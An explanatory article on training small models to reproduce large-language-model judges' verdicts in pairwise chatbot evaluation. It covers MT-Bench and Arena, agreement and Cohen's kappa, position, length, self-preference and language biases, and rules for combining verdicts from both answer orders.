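# Training small models to reproduce LLM judges' verdicts in pairwise chatbot evaluation

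## Pairwise chatbot evaluation and the reason for a small judge

In pairwise chatbot evaluation, two chatbots answer the same question and a judge decides which answer is better. The judge can be a person, but since 2023 it has often been a large language model (LLM), the kind of program that also powers the chatbots. Researchers call this LLM-as-a-judge. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of it.

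An LLM judge costs less than a panel of people, but it still costs money, and it often runs on the servers of a company that can change it at any time. Evaluators can get around both problems through distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The larger model, called the teacher, judges a big collection of answers once. The smaller model, called the small judge, learns to reproduce those verdicts and does the judging from then on.

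### One pair, from question to label

A pair is one question or conversation together with two chatbots' answers to it. Suppose a user wants to know why bread goes stale faster in the fridge. The judge receives a single block of text with four parts:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Compare the two answers for helpfulness, accuracy and depth. Ignore their order and their length. Explain briefly, then give a verdict: A, B or tie. |
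| Question | Why does bread go stale faster in the fridge? |
| Answer A | Cold makes the starch in bread recrystallise faster, and that firms the crumb. Keep bread at room temperature, or freeze it. |
| Answer B | Fridge air is dry and pulls the moisture out of the loaf. Wrap the bread tightly, squeeze out the air and keep it away from the fan. A few minutes in a hot oven will bring a stale loaf back. |

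Answer A gets the cause right. Answer B is longer and has more tips, but it is wrong about the main cause, since bread firms up in the fridge even when it cannot dry out.

The instructions are a shortened version of Zheng and colleagues' prompt. The full prompt also lists relevance, creativity and level of detail, and it requires the final verdict as a letter in a fixed format so that a program can extract it. The verdict can be that the first answer is better, that the second is better, or that they tie. Telling the judge to ignore the order of the answers does not reliably work, because many judges have a position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of its place in the prompt.

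Suppose the teacher returns "first answer better". That output, from one call to the judge, is a verdict. A careful evaluator then does a position swap, judging the same pair again with answer B first. If the teacher now returns "second answer better", both verdicts favour the answer about starch, and the evaluator records it as the winner. This record is the label, the single result for the pair once all its verdicts are in. If the teacher had returned "first answer better" both times, the verdicts would have favoured different answers, and the evaluator would have needed a rule for combining them.

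The small judge trains on labels. The labels from many questions also give each chatbot a win rate, the share of pairs it wins against another chatbot.

### MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena

Much of the research on LLM judges takes its pairs from two collections that Zheng and colleagues introduced. The first, MT-Bench, is a fixed set of 80 two-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, mathematics, coding, science, and the humanities and social sciences. One question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. Six chatbots answered all 80 questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on pairs of answers. Six chatbots make 15 pairings, so judging every pairing on every turn takes 2,400 comparisons.

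The researchers first put the two turns in separate prompts, but GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, sometimes attributed an earlier answer to the wrong chatbot. In one case the follow-up asked for a plan for "your second example", and GPT-4 marked an answer down for not using the second example from the other chatbot's list. The researchers then put both complete conversations in one prompt, which greatly reduced the problem.

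Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a public website with no fixed questions. Visitors type whatever they like, two anonymous chatbots answer side by side, and the visitor votes for the left answer, the right answer, "tie" or "both are bad". The site reveals the chatbots' names only after the vote. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that the site had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024, with 77% of conversations in English. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that every major AI lab now uses the site's leaderboard.

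MT-Bench is therefore small, controlled and easy to repeat, while Arena is large and close to what people ask. Neither can be used directly as a training set for a judge. MT-Bench has too few questions, and Arena's public log of 1.8 million votes up to August 2024 leaves out the text of the questions and answers, so trainers depend on smaller releases that include the conversations. Arena's fourth button, "both are bad", also has no counterpart among the three verdicts. Zheng and colleagues counted it as a tie when they trained a judge on Arena votes.

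### Two answers at once, or one at a time

A program cannot mark the bread answers the way it marks a multiple-choice test, because a good explanation can take many forms and there is no reference text to check it against. A person or a model has to judge their quality. The alternative to pairwise comparison is single-answer grading, in which the judge scores each answer on its own, for example from 1 to 10, and the evaluator then compares the scores.

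Chiang and colleagues chose comparison for Arena because they saw no way to hold so many different voters to one grading standard. Two voters who would score the same answer differently can still each say which of two answers they prefer. Standards also change over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million Arena votes on pairs of models that had not changed between May 2023 and August 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair of models rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Yet in 2024, among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend. If training data counts "both are bad" votes as ties, later votes will contain more ties than earlier ones because voters became harder to please, even if the answers are no closer in quality.

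For an LLM judge, the best direct test of separate scoring against pairwise comparison comes from Landesberg (2026), *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, which had GPT-5 judge the same 7,000 pairs with both methods. When GPT-5 scored each answer separately from 0 to 100, the two scores were equal on 59.8% of pairs, partly because it used only about twenty different scores. When it saw both answers together and was allowed to call a tie, it did so on 3.9% of pairs. On the 3,662 pairs where the separate scores tied but the reference labels had a winner, the direct comparison picked that winner 78.5% of the time.

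There is a serious case against pairwise comparison, however. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) had a model rewrite the losing answers from MT-Bench pairs to sound more confident, wordy or flattering, aiming to leave their quality unchanged. The rewriting turned the loser into the winner in about 35% of pairwise comparisons, against 9% when the judges scored each answer separately. In another test, the two answers were designed to follow their instructions equally well. Separate scores were equal in 85% to 93% of cases, while pairwise judges called a tie in no more than 7.3%. The judges were four open models from 2024, two of them with only 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so the exact rates may not carry over to stronger teachers.

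These results are more consistent than they first appear, because comparing two answers side by side magnifies small differences, both real and irrelevant. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) gives an example of irrelevant differences being magnified. GPT-4o-mini's average scores for two sets of answers differed by only 0.19 points out of 10, but it still picked winners when comparing them directly, and on many questions the winner changed from one call to the next. Pairwise comparison is therefore the right choice for finding out which of two chatbots is better, but a single verdict on a close pair is weak evidence, so one has to ask the judge more than once.

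The number of pairings also grows faster than the number of chatbots. Comparing *n* chatbots with one another takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairings, which is 15 for six chatbots and 1,225 for fifty. Zheng and colleagues therefore used single scores instead when they evaluated variants of their own model.

### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

To find out whether a small judge reproduces its teacher, an evaluator has both of them label the same pairs and counts the matches. Here are invented counts for 100 pairs:

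| | Small judge: A wins | Small judge: B wins | Small judge: tie | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher: A wins | 36 | 4 | 5 | 45 |
| Teacher: B wins | 4 | 26 | 5 | 35 |
| Teacher: tie | 6 | 4 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 46 | 34 | 20 | 100 |

Agreement with ties is the share of all pairs on which the two labels match. The matches lie on the diagonal and total 36 + 26 + 10 = 72 of the 100 pairs, so agreement is 72%. Agreement without ties leaves out every pair that either judge called a tie. The judges agree on 62 of the remaining 70 pairs, or 89%.

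The same small judge produced both figures. The gap can be even larger. When Zheng and colleagues compared GPT-4's pairwise labels on MT-Bench's first turn with labels they derived from the scores GPT-4 gave each answer on its own, agreement was 70% with ties (1,138 votes) and 97% without (662 votes). A percentage without ties means little unless the number of discarded pairs is also reported, because a judge can do well on this measure by calling a tie whenever the choice is hard.

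Some agreement is luck. If answer A wins 90% of the pairs, a judge that always names A will match 90% of the labels without reading anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if each judge assigned labels at random in its usual proportions. In the table the teacher picks A 45% of the time and the small judge 46%, so by chance they would both pick A on 0.45 × 0.46 = 20.7% of pairs. The same calculation gives 11.9% for B and 4.0% for ties, for a total *p*ₑ of 36.6%. Kappa is then (0.72 − 0.366) / (1 − 0.366), or 0.56. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The judge that always names A would get 0.

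Kappa also depends on how ties are treated. On the 70 pairs without ties, it is 0.77. In *Reliability without Validity*, a test of 21 LLM judges, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) appear to compare figures with and without ties. They warn that 85% agreement with people on MT-Bench corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.48, and they attribute the gap to chance. But their agreement figure excludes the pairs that people called ties, while their kappa apparently includes them. With three labels and chance agreement of one third, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. A kappa of 0.48 corresponds to raw agreement of about 65%, which is close to what Zheng and colleagues found between GPT-4 and people with ties included. Norman and colleagues' advice to report kappa is sound, but most of the drop they describe comes from the ties.

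### Why train a small judge

The oldest reason for using a small judge is cost. Zheng and colleagues gave this reason in 2023, when they trained Vicuna-13B, an open model with 13 billion parameters, on 20,000 Arena votes as a cheaper stand-in for GPT-4. This was not distillation, since the labels came from people. Judging can cost more than producing the output being judged. In one test in *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), 1,802 judge calls cost more than twice as much as the file conversions they assessed. Position swaps double the number of calls, and repeating each question multiplies it again. With a small judge, the evaluator pays for the teacher's swapped and repeated calls only once, when making the labels.

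*SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) adds speed and privacy as reasons to use a small judge. Models of up to 14 billion parameters run on a single graphics processor, so evaluators don't have to wait for a remote service, and the text never leaves their own network. Privacy matters most when the pairs contain real users' conversations.

A company can update a hosted judge without renaming it, so a team that sees its chatbot's scores fall cannot tell whether the chatbot got worse or the judge got stricter. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) presents a statistical alarm for this, which re-scores a fixed set of human-labelled items at regular intervals. When Li replaced one Gemini model with another as the judge, the alarm caught the change in all 60 runs. Evaluators can therefore use a hosted judge if they keep running the checks. A dated version of the model also helps for as long as the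 vendor offers it. A small judge on the evaluator's own disk, including any faults it has, stays the same until the evaluator replaces it.

Laddha and colleagues tested 16 small models without further training. The best of them at deciding whether an answer was correct, given a reference solution, was Phi-4, which was right 89.55% of the time. On MT-Bench conversations, where there is no reference solution, Phi-4's quality scores had a rank correlation of just 0.21 with those of much larger models, and the best small model reached 0.57. The test used single scores rather than pairs, but it suggests that small models are weakest on the open-ended material that pairwise evaluation is for, which is a reason to train them.

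A small judge differs from a reward model, though both learn from preferences between answers. A reward model takes a question and one answer and returns a score. Comparing two answers means comparing their scores, so the order of the answers cannot matter. Developers usually train a reward model to steer another model's training towards high-scoring answers. A small judge takes both answers together and returns a verdict, and developers use it to evaluate existing chatbots.

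The evaluator first measures the teacher's biases, because a small judge that copies its teacher well will copy those too. The evaluator needs to know the size of these biases to decide how many calls each pair needs and how to turn the verdicts into labels. The next step is to train the small judge. Before putting it into use, the evaluator tests it on pairs it has not seen, comparing its verdicts with both the teacher's labels and people's, since the teacher can be wrong.

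## Measuring a judge's biases before using its labels

An evaluator can test a candidate teacher by changing something that should not affect the verdict, such as the order of the two answers or the amount of padding in one of them, and counting how often the verdict changes. Self-preference needs a different test, because changing who wrote an answer also changes the answer. To measure it, the evaluator can compare the judge's verdicts with human verdicts.

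| Bias | What the evaluator does | Sign of bias |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Judges each pair in both orders | The same place wins both times |
| Length | Pads an answer without adding content | The padded answer beats the original |
| Self-preference | Compares verdicts on the judge's own answers with human votes on the same pairs | The judge's answers win more often than people say they should |
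| Language | Translates one of the two answers | The translated answer loses more often |

The tests have to use the prompt and the kind of material the teacher will label, because results on one prompt do not carry over to another. The usual measure of position bias is swap consistency, the share of pairs on which the judge favours the same answer in both orders or declares a tie in both. When Zheng and colleagues asked judges for two scores instead of a winner, GPT-3.5's swap consistency rose from 46.2% to 55.0%, while GPT-4's fell from 65.0% to 51.2%.

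### Position

The figures for the original prompt come from a deliberately hard test by Zheng and colleagues. They called GPT-3.5 twice on each of MT-Bench's 80 first-turn questions to get pairs of very similar answers, and three judges compared each pair in both orders. Swap consistency was 65.0% for GPT-4, 46.2% for GPT-3.5 and 23.8% for Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model. Most inconsistent verdicts favoured the first answer, which happened on 30.0% of all 80 pairs with GPT-4, 50.0% with GPT-3.5 and 75.0% with Claude-v1.

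Part of Claude-v1's bias was towards whichever answer carried the name "Assistant A". When the researchers renamed the assistants in the prompt, the share of pairs on which it favoured the first answer fell from 75.0% to 11.2%, and the share on which it favoured the second rose from zero to 28.7%.

The test also showed that position bias occurs mostly on close pairs, a finding that has held up even though all three models are long out of date. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 67.5% of pairs when GPT-3.5 faced Claude-v1, 73.8% when it faced Vicuna-13B, and 98.8% when it faced LLaMA-13B, a much weaker model without chat training. These percentages are consistent with 80 pairs per comparison, which would mean the order mattered on only one pair in the last. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) reports the same pattern for newer small judges, including GPT-5.4-mini.

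The subject of a question also affects consistency, for a similar reason. Zheng and colleagues found that verdicts were consistent on 86.0% of comparisons in mathematics but only 42.0% in writing and 36.0% in the humanities. They do not give the number of comparisons per category, but every figure is a multiple of 2%, which would fit 50. One of two answers to a mathematics problem is often plainly wrong, whereas two travel blog posts can be equally good. Consistent verdicts are not necessarily accurate, however, and the researchers note that the confident verdicts on mathematics were often wrong.

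A test set of lopsided pairs or identical answers will make almost any judge appear free of position bias. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five judges 50 pairs of identical answers and concluded that position bias is now negligible. But the judges of 2023 also passed that test, since they always called identical answers a tie. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) found that its judges called every pair of identical plain answers a tie, but that order affected their verdicts once one of the answers displayed citations.

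With a large collection of pairs, one call per pair is enough to check a judge for position bias. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, randomized the answer order in 27,734 pairs and had three judges each pick a winner once per pair. Each position should then win about half the time, as it did in the human votes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the second answer on 61.2% of the pairs, GPT-5.1 on 53.1% and Gemini 3 Flash on 52.1%.

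These figures set an upper limit on swap consistency, though they don't measure it directly. If the researchers had judged every pair in both orders, each consistent pair would have given one win to each position. For the second position to win 61.2% overall, the share of pairs it won twice would have to exceed the share the first position won twice by 22.4 percentage points (2 × 61.2 − 100). Claude Sonnet 4.5's swap consistency on this material can therefore be no higher than about 78%. It could be much lower, because inconsistent pairs that favor opposite positions cancel out in this count.

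The full test needs both orders. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, ran it on 1,000 pairs of news summaries with a prompt that asked for a single letter and no explanation:

| Judge | Same result in both orders | First place won twice | Second place won twice | Other change, such as a tie in one order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 858 | 38 | 68 | 36 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 671 | 27 | 273 | 29 |
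| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92 | 1 | 794 | 113 |

Zhang and colleagues give their percentages as shares of the pairs on which order changed the result. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge, the response shown second won in both orders on 47.9% of these pairs. There were only 142 such pairs, so this is 6.8% of all 1,000.

They also show why a single order cannot separate bias from quality on any one pair. Their model works with log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that the judge picks answer A divided by the chance that it picks answer B:

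log-odds with A first = 2θ + 2β

log-odds with B first = 2θ − 2β

Let θ be the judge's preference for answer A on its merits, and β its preference for whichever answer comes first. The log-odds that the judge picks A are 2(θ + β) when A comes first and 2(θ − β) when A comes second. Results from only one order can't separate θ from β, so a good answer shown second can look the same as a worse answer shown first. With both orders, adding the two log-odds gives 4θ and subtracting the second from the first gives 4β. Suppose a judge picks A 80% of the time when A comes first and 40% of the time when A comes second, leaving ties aside. The log-odds are 1.39 and −0.41, so θ is about 0.25 and β is about 0.45. Without position bias, this judge would pick A about 62% of the time.

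Zhang and colleagues estimated β at −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The uncertainty range for DeepSeek-V4-Flash includes zero. When two answers are equally good, these values mean the judges favour the second by odds of about 1.2 to 1, 3 to 1 and 110 to 1, respectively. These estimates are rough because the model treats the bias as the same on every pair, and because the method estimated β at 1.40 in a simulation where the researchers had set it to 2.0. The raw counts in the table don't depend on the model.

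The size and direction of a judge's position bias can change from one test to another. GPT-4o-mini favoured the second position on these summaries, but in *The Coin Flip Judge?* the first answer won most of its verdicts on 21 of 29 questions. Norman and colleagues measured how far the first position's share of wins lay from one half on 2,391 MT-Bench pairs, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only 0.041. On the news summaries, the same measure would be roughly 0.4. The material and the prompts both differed, so it is impossible to tell which caused the change, but a published score clearly cannot replace a test on one's own pairs.

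Newer and larger judges can still change their verdicts when the two answers swap positions. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 contradicted itself after a swap on 46.0% of the pairs in one collection of long answers and 55.6% in another. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges each compared 1,200 pairs without the option of a tie. GPT-OSS-120b chose the same position in both orders on 24% of pairs, the lowest rate, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so on 53%, the highest.

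Forcing the judge to choose also hides whether it saw a difference, since an even split between A and B can come from real preferences or from coin flips on ties. It is better to allow ties and to count reversals separately from pairs that were tied in only one order, because a reversal means that the winner depended on the order, while a tie in one order may only mean that the pair was close.

### Length and formatting

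Testing for length bias requires a longer answer that is no better than the original. Zheng and colleagues took 23 MT-Bench answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the items without adding information, and put the rephrased items in front of the originals. A list of five items became a list of ten that made each point twice. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version on 21 of the 23 answers (91.3%), and GPT-4 did on 2 (8.7%). In one example, GPT-3.5 rated the repetitive answer as more comprehensive.

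Soumik's study has a more recent counterpart, which expands 50 answers to about 2.8 times their length. The score is the share of pairs on which the judge prefers the longer version minus the share on which it prefers the shorter one, so 0 means no overall preference and 1 means the judge always prefers the longer version.

| Judge | Preference for the longer answer | Preference for markdown formatting |
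|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

With 50 pairs, GPT-4o's score reflects a difference of two pairs and Claude Sonnet 4's a difference of six, so neither is good evidence of a bias toward shorter responses. The scores of Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are too large to dismiss for this reason.

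Soumik added a control that any test of length bias should include. In 25 further pairs, one answer was a cut-off version of the other, so the longer answer was better. All five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. Without this control, a judge that always preferred the shorter answer would appear to have no length bias.

Norman and colleagues found less sign of length bias. For all 21 judges, the correlation between the verdict and the difference in length between the two answers was below 0.011. But they used ordinary MT-Bench pairs, in which length and quality vary together, so the correlation cannot isolate the effect of length. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a correlation of 0.0025 in their study but scored +0.40 in Soumik's padding test, which is better evidence because it holds the content nearly fixed.

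The last column of the table comes from pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other in markdown, which produces headings, bullet points and bold text. Formatting can make an answer easier to read, so a preference for it isn't automatically a bias. To check, Soumik had two people judge 30 of these pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it on 73% to 97% of the same pairs. The sample is small, but the gap is wide. An evaluator who already tests for length bias can test for formatting bias with little extra work.

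### The judge's own answers

A high win rate for a judge's own answers doesn't by itself show bias, because a strong judge is usually a strong chatbot too. Human votes on the same pairs give a first correction for answer quality. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate 25% higher. But both judges also favoured some other chatbots more than people did, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself at all. The researchers concluded that they could not tell whether the judges had a self-preference bias.

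A gap between the judge's preferences and people's can also come from taste that the judge shares with a chatbot. Wedgwood and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 preferred answers from OpenAI's models 12 percentage points more often than people did. In about a quarter of the cases where GPT-5.1 chose the OpenAI answer and people did not, the answers differed in how they handled an inappropriate request. GPT-5.1 favors refusals more than people do, so it might have preferred the same refusal from any company's chatbot. An evaluator should therefore calculate the gap for several chatbots and suspect self-preference only if the gap is largest for the judge's own answers.

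Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, used a stricter control for self-preference. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was wrong, or worse than a rival's, and measured how often the judge still voted for it. Earlier studies had counted all of these votes as self-preference. The new study then replaced the judge's answer with another model's answer that had also lost to the same rival, and measured again. If the judge votes for the replacement just as often, it is failing to spot errors. Only the amount by which the first rate exceeds the second is evidence of self-preference.

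On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers an average of 35.5% of its vote, only 0.3 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers, which served as the control (145 questions). Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers 62.0%, 19.3 points more than the control (50 questions). Across 37,448 pairs, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control, and half of the experiments lost their statistical significance.

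Most of what earlier studies called self-preference was poor judging on hard questions, but some of it was real, and it tended to be stronger in larger models. These findings call for caution because the judges were older models such as GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, and because other LLMs decided which answer was worse on open-ended tasks. However, *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports a similar result for newer judges. GPT-5.5 scored its own answers 0.86 points higher than other models' answers and Claude Opus 4.7 scored its own 0.51 points higher, while Grok 4.3 scored its own 0.67 points lower. The apparent self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for other differences between the answers.

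Chat answers rarely have a certified right and wrong version, which makes Roytburg and colleagues' control hard to apply. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, uses a simpler design that needs no answer key. It compares the rank an answer gets from the model that wrote it with the average rank it gets from outside judges. All the judges rank the same text, so its quality cancels out. The design can't tell favouritism from unusual taste, but it measures how far a judge's treatment of its own answers departs from that of other judges, which is the practical problem for labelling. The test should also include answers from models related to the judge, because *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites several studies in which judges favoured models from their own family or models that behaved like them.

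### Language and fluency

Translation replaces every word of an answer, so it changes the wording even more than the rewrites in Tripathi and colleagues' test do, but it is supposed to keep the content the same.

*Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judges on 11,478 multiple-choice questions, each available in 15 languages. The judges compared the correct option with a wrong one. When both options were in the same language, the judges were most accurate in European languages and least accurate in Swahili and Yoruba, where two judges did little better than guessing. The gap between languages was smaller in mathematics and engineering than in subjects such as psychology and business.

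In the next test, the two answers were in different languages. In one run the correct answer was in English and the wrong one in another language, such as Chinese, and in another run the languages were swapped. A judge that ignores language would be equally accurate in both. Most judges did better when the correct answer was in English, although the prompt included an instruction not to consider language. When the question was also in the other language, Aya-Expanse-32B still almost always leaned towards English, while M-Prometheus-14B leaned towards the language of the question. Because of cost, GPT-5.1 judged the mixed pairs in only one order, so its result may include some position bias.

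One explanation is that judges prefer familiar text. Perplexity measures this familiarity and is lower for text the model can predict more easily. For M-Prometheus-14B, preference correlated with the difference in perplexity at only about −0.3 to −0.4, which accounts for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation. Language still had an effect after controlling for perplexity, most of all for languages with little training data, such as Yoruba. A judge that passes a test with clumsy English may therefore still fail on Yoruba, so each language needs its own test.

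These results come from short exam answers and one-digit verdicts, so the bias sizes may not hold for long conversations, but the test design can be reused. An evaluator takes pairs with a clear winner and makes one version with only the winner translated and another with only the loser translated. The judge then compares the answers in each version in both orders. A fluent speaker has to check the translations, or the test will measure the translator's mistakes.

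### Deciding whether a teacher is usable

Agreement with people is not enough to justify choosing a judge as the teacher. Wedgwood and colleagues' three judges agreed with human votes at nearly the same rate, between 68.0% and 70.5%, although one had a far stronger position bias than the others. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) warns that agreement alone can hide a judge's peculiarities, and advises choosing a judge whose biases the intended use can tolerate.

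The tests need enough pairs to give useful estimates. A swap consistency of 65% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points when measured on 80 pairs, and about 4 points when measured on 500.

Asking a judge about each pair in both orders can cancel much of its position bias, so the decision to use it depends mostly on how many extra calls are needed to make up for pairs on which its verdicts disagree. At two calls per pair, DeepSeek-V4-Flash needed about 2.3 calls for each news-summary pair with a consistent result, GPT-4o-mini needed 3.0, and Claude Haiku 4.5 needed almost 22. The first two are usable on news summaries, but Claude Haiku 4.5 is not with the prompt tested, because the few pairs it judges consistently are likely to be the easy ones.

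Repeating the same call does not help with position bias, because a judge that always picks the first answer will pick it again each time. In Norman and colleagues' tests, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave almost the same verdicts every time (a reliability above 0.95) but had two of the strongest position biases.

Swapping the order of the answers doesn't remove the other biases, because length, formatting, authorship and language stay with the answer. For these, the evaluator has to compare the size of the bias with the difference the labels are meant to detect. If people would split evenly between an OpenAI chatbot and a rival, a judge with a 12-point preference for OpenAI's answers, like GPT-5.1's, would show a clear win for OpenAI. The same judge could still label pairs in which neither answer comes from OpenAI.

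The evaluator can therefore correct much of the bias by choosing which pairs the teacher labels. Answers from the teacher's own model family can be left out or given to a teacher from another company, and people can judge the languages that the teacher judges poorly. To counter biases toward length and formatting, the training set needs enough pairs in which the shorter or plainer answer is better, with people checking those labels. If the teacher prefers padded answers even on these pairs, the evaluator should look for another teacher.

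## Asking in both orders and turning two verdicts into one label

In a position swap, the call with answer A first and the call with answer B first should be separate conversations, so that the teacher's first verdict cannot influence its second. The two prompts are otherwise identical.

The verdicts name positions, so a program has to map them back to the answers, as in the bread example, before it combines them. A program that skips this step will treat a judge that always picks the first answer as perfectly consistent. After the mapping, there are nine possible outcomes:

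| | B first: A wins | B first: B wins | B first: tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first: A wins | A wins | Reversal (first place won twice) | A once, tie once |
| A first: B wins | Reversal (second place won twice) | B wins | B once, tie once |
| A first: tie | A once, tie once | B once, tie once | Tie in both orders |

The three outcomes on the diagonal give a label directly. The other six are conflicts, and the evaluator needs a rule for them. Two are reversals, and four are ties in one order only.

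### What a position swap removes

Suppose that the judge has to pick a winner. Let *d* be the first answer's lead in quality, as the judge sees it, and *b* the offset that the judge gives to whatever comes first. Then

chance of choosing the first answer = σ(*d* + *b*)

where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) is the logistic function, which turns log-odds into a probability. This is the BayesJudge model from the previous section, with *d* = 2θ and *b* = 2β. Statisticians use the same offset for home advantage in sport, in a model that *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* traces to Davidson and Beaver in 1977.

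If A leads by 0.4 and *b* is 1, the judge chooses A with probability σ(1.4) = 0.80 when A comes first. When B comes first, *d* is −0.4, so the judge chooses B with probability σ(0.6) = 0.65 and A with probability 0.35. The log-odds for A are 1.4 when A comes first and −0.6 when B does. As in BayesJudge, combining the two cancels the offset, and their average is A's lead of 0.4. Without position bias, the judge would choose A with probability σ(0.4) = 0.60.

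Averaging the two probabilities instead gives 58%, which still favours A, but by less. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proves that averaging probabilities always keeps the same answer ahead, and always shrinks its lead if the judge has any position bias.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *OSCAR* that, on close pairs, averaging shrinks the lead to about 1 − *D*² of its original size, where *D* is the judge's chance of choosing the first of two equally good answers minus its chance of choosing the second. In the example, *D* is 0.46, so 79% of the lead remains. For a judge that picks the first of two equally good answers 90% of the time, only 36% remains. The formula closely matched the shrinkage the researchers measured in 15 real judges.

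In one test, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B chose the first answer more than 99% of the time when it saw pairs in both orders. Averaging the two verdicts makes such a judge look impartial because every chatbot's win rate ends up near 50%, but it removes almost all trace of the judge's preferences. Two teachers with the same preferences can therefore produce different win rates if one has a stronger position bias.

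With one independent call in each order, both verdicts favour A in 0.80 × 0.35 = 28% of cases and both favour B in 0.20 × 0.65 = 13%. The remaining 59% are conflicts, made up of the 52% of all cases where the judge picks the first answer shown in both calls and the 7% where it picks the second in both.

A wins 69% of the consistent cases, compared with the 60% it would win without position bias. Among these cases, the odds in A's favour are the product of its odds in the two orders, e^1.4 × e^(−0.6) = e^0.8. Multiplying the odds cancels the offset but doubles the lead, so throwing out the conflicts removes the position bias but exaggerates A's advantage.

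Conflicts can occur without position bias. With *b* = 0, independent calls on this pair would still conflict 48% of the time, but the first position would win both calls as often as the second. An uneven split between these two kinds of conflict indicates position bias.

*Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) checks whether verdicts change when the call is repeated in the same order, with ten runs on each of 80 questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same verdict all ten times on 92.5% of the questions, whichever answer came first. Random variation is therefore unlikely to explain why Haiku's result depended on the order for 91% of the news-summary pairs in the BayesJudge test, although the two tests used different material and prompts.

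### Rules for conflicts

The table applies six rules to the worked example. Without position bias, A's win rate would be 59.9%.

| Rule for a conflict | A's win rate | Share of pairs with a label |
|---|---|---|
| Record a tie, worth half a win | 57.8% | 100% |
| Pick the winner at random | 57.8% | 100% |
| Average the probabilities | 57.8% | 100% |
| Average the log-odds | 59.9% | 100% |
| Discard the pair | 69.0% | 41% |
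| Ask again in both orders until the verdicts agree | 69.0% | 100% |

Zheng and colleagues recorded conflicting verdicts as ties, so an answer had to win in both orders to count as the winner. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) counts a tie as half a win for each side when calculating a win rate.

Guan and Du (2026), in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, pick a winner at random when the two verdicts conflict. They run knockout tournaments between candidate solutions to a problem, so one candidate has to advance. For labelling, this rule wastes a call. Choosing at random between conflicting verdicts is the same as keeping one of the two calls at random, since it doesn't matter which call is kept when the verdicts agree. A single call in a random order would give the same distribution of results, and Zheng and colleagues suggest this method for large collections.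 If every pair were like the one in the example, random picks would need about 2.5 times as many pairs as half-wins to reach the same precision.

Averaging over the two orders requires a probability for each possible verdict, which some models provide. *Generalised Probabilistic Modelling and Improved Uncertainty Estimation in Comparative LLM-as-a-judge* (2025) averages A's probability over the two orders. *TrustJudge* (2025) adds up the probabilities for each verdict (a win for A, a win for B or a tie) over both orders, then records the verdict with the largest total, with an optional tolerance for ties. Recording only that verdict turns a 58% chance that A wins into a plain win for A. An evaluator can avoid this by keeping the probabilities as a soft label.

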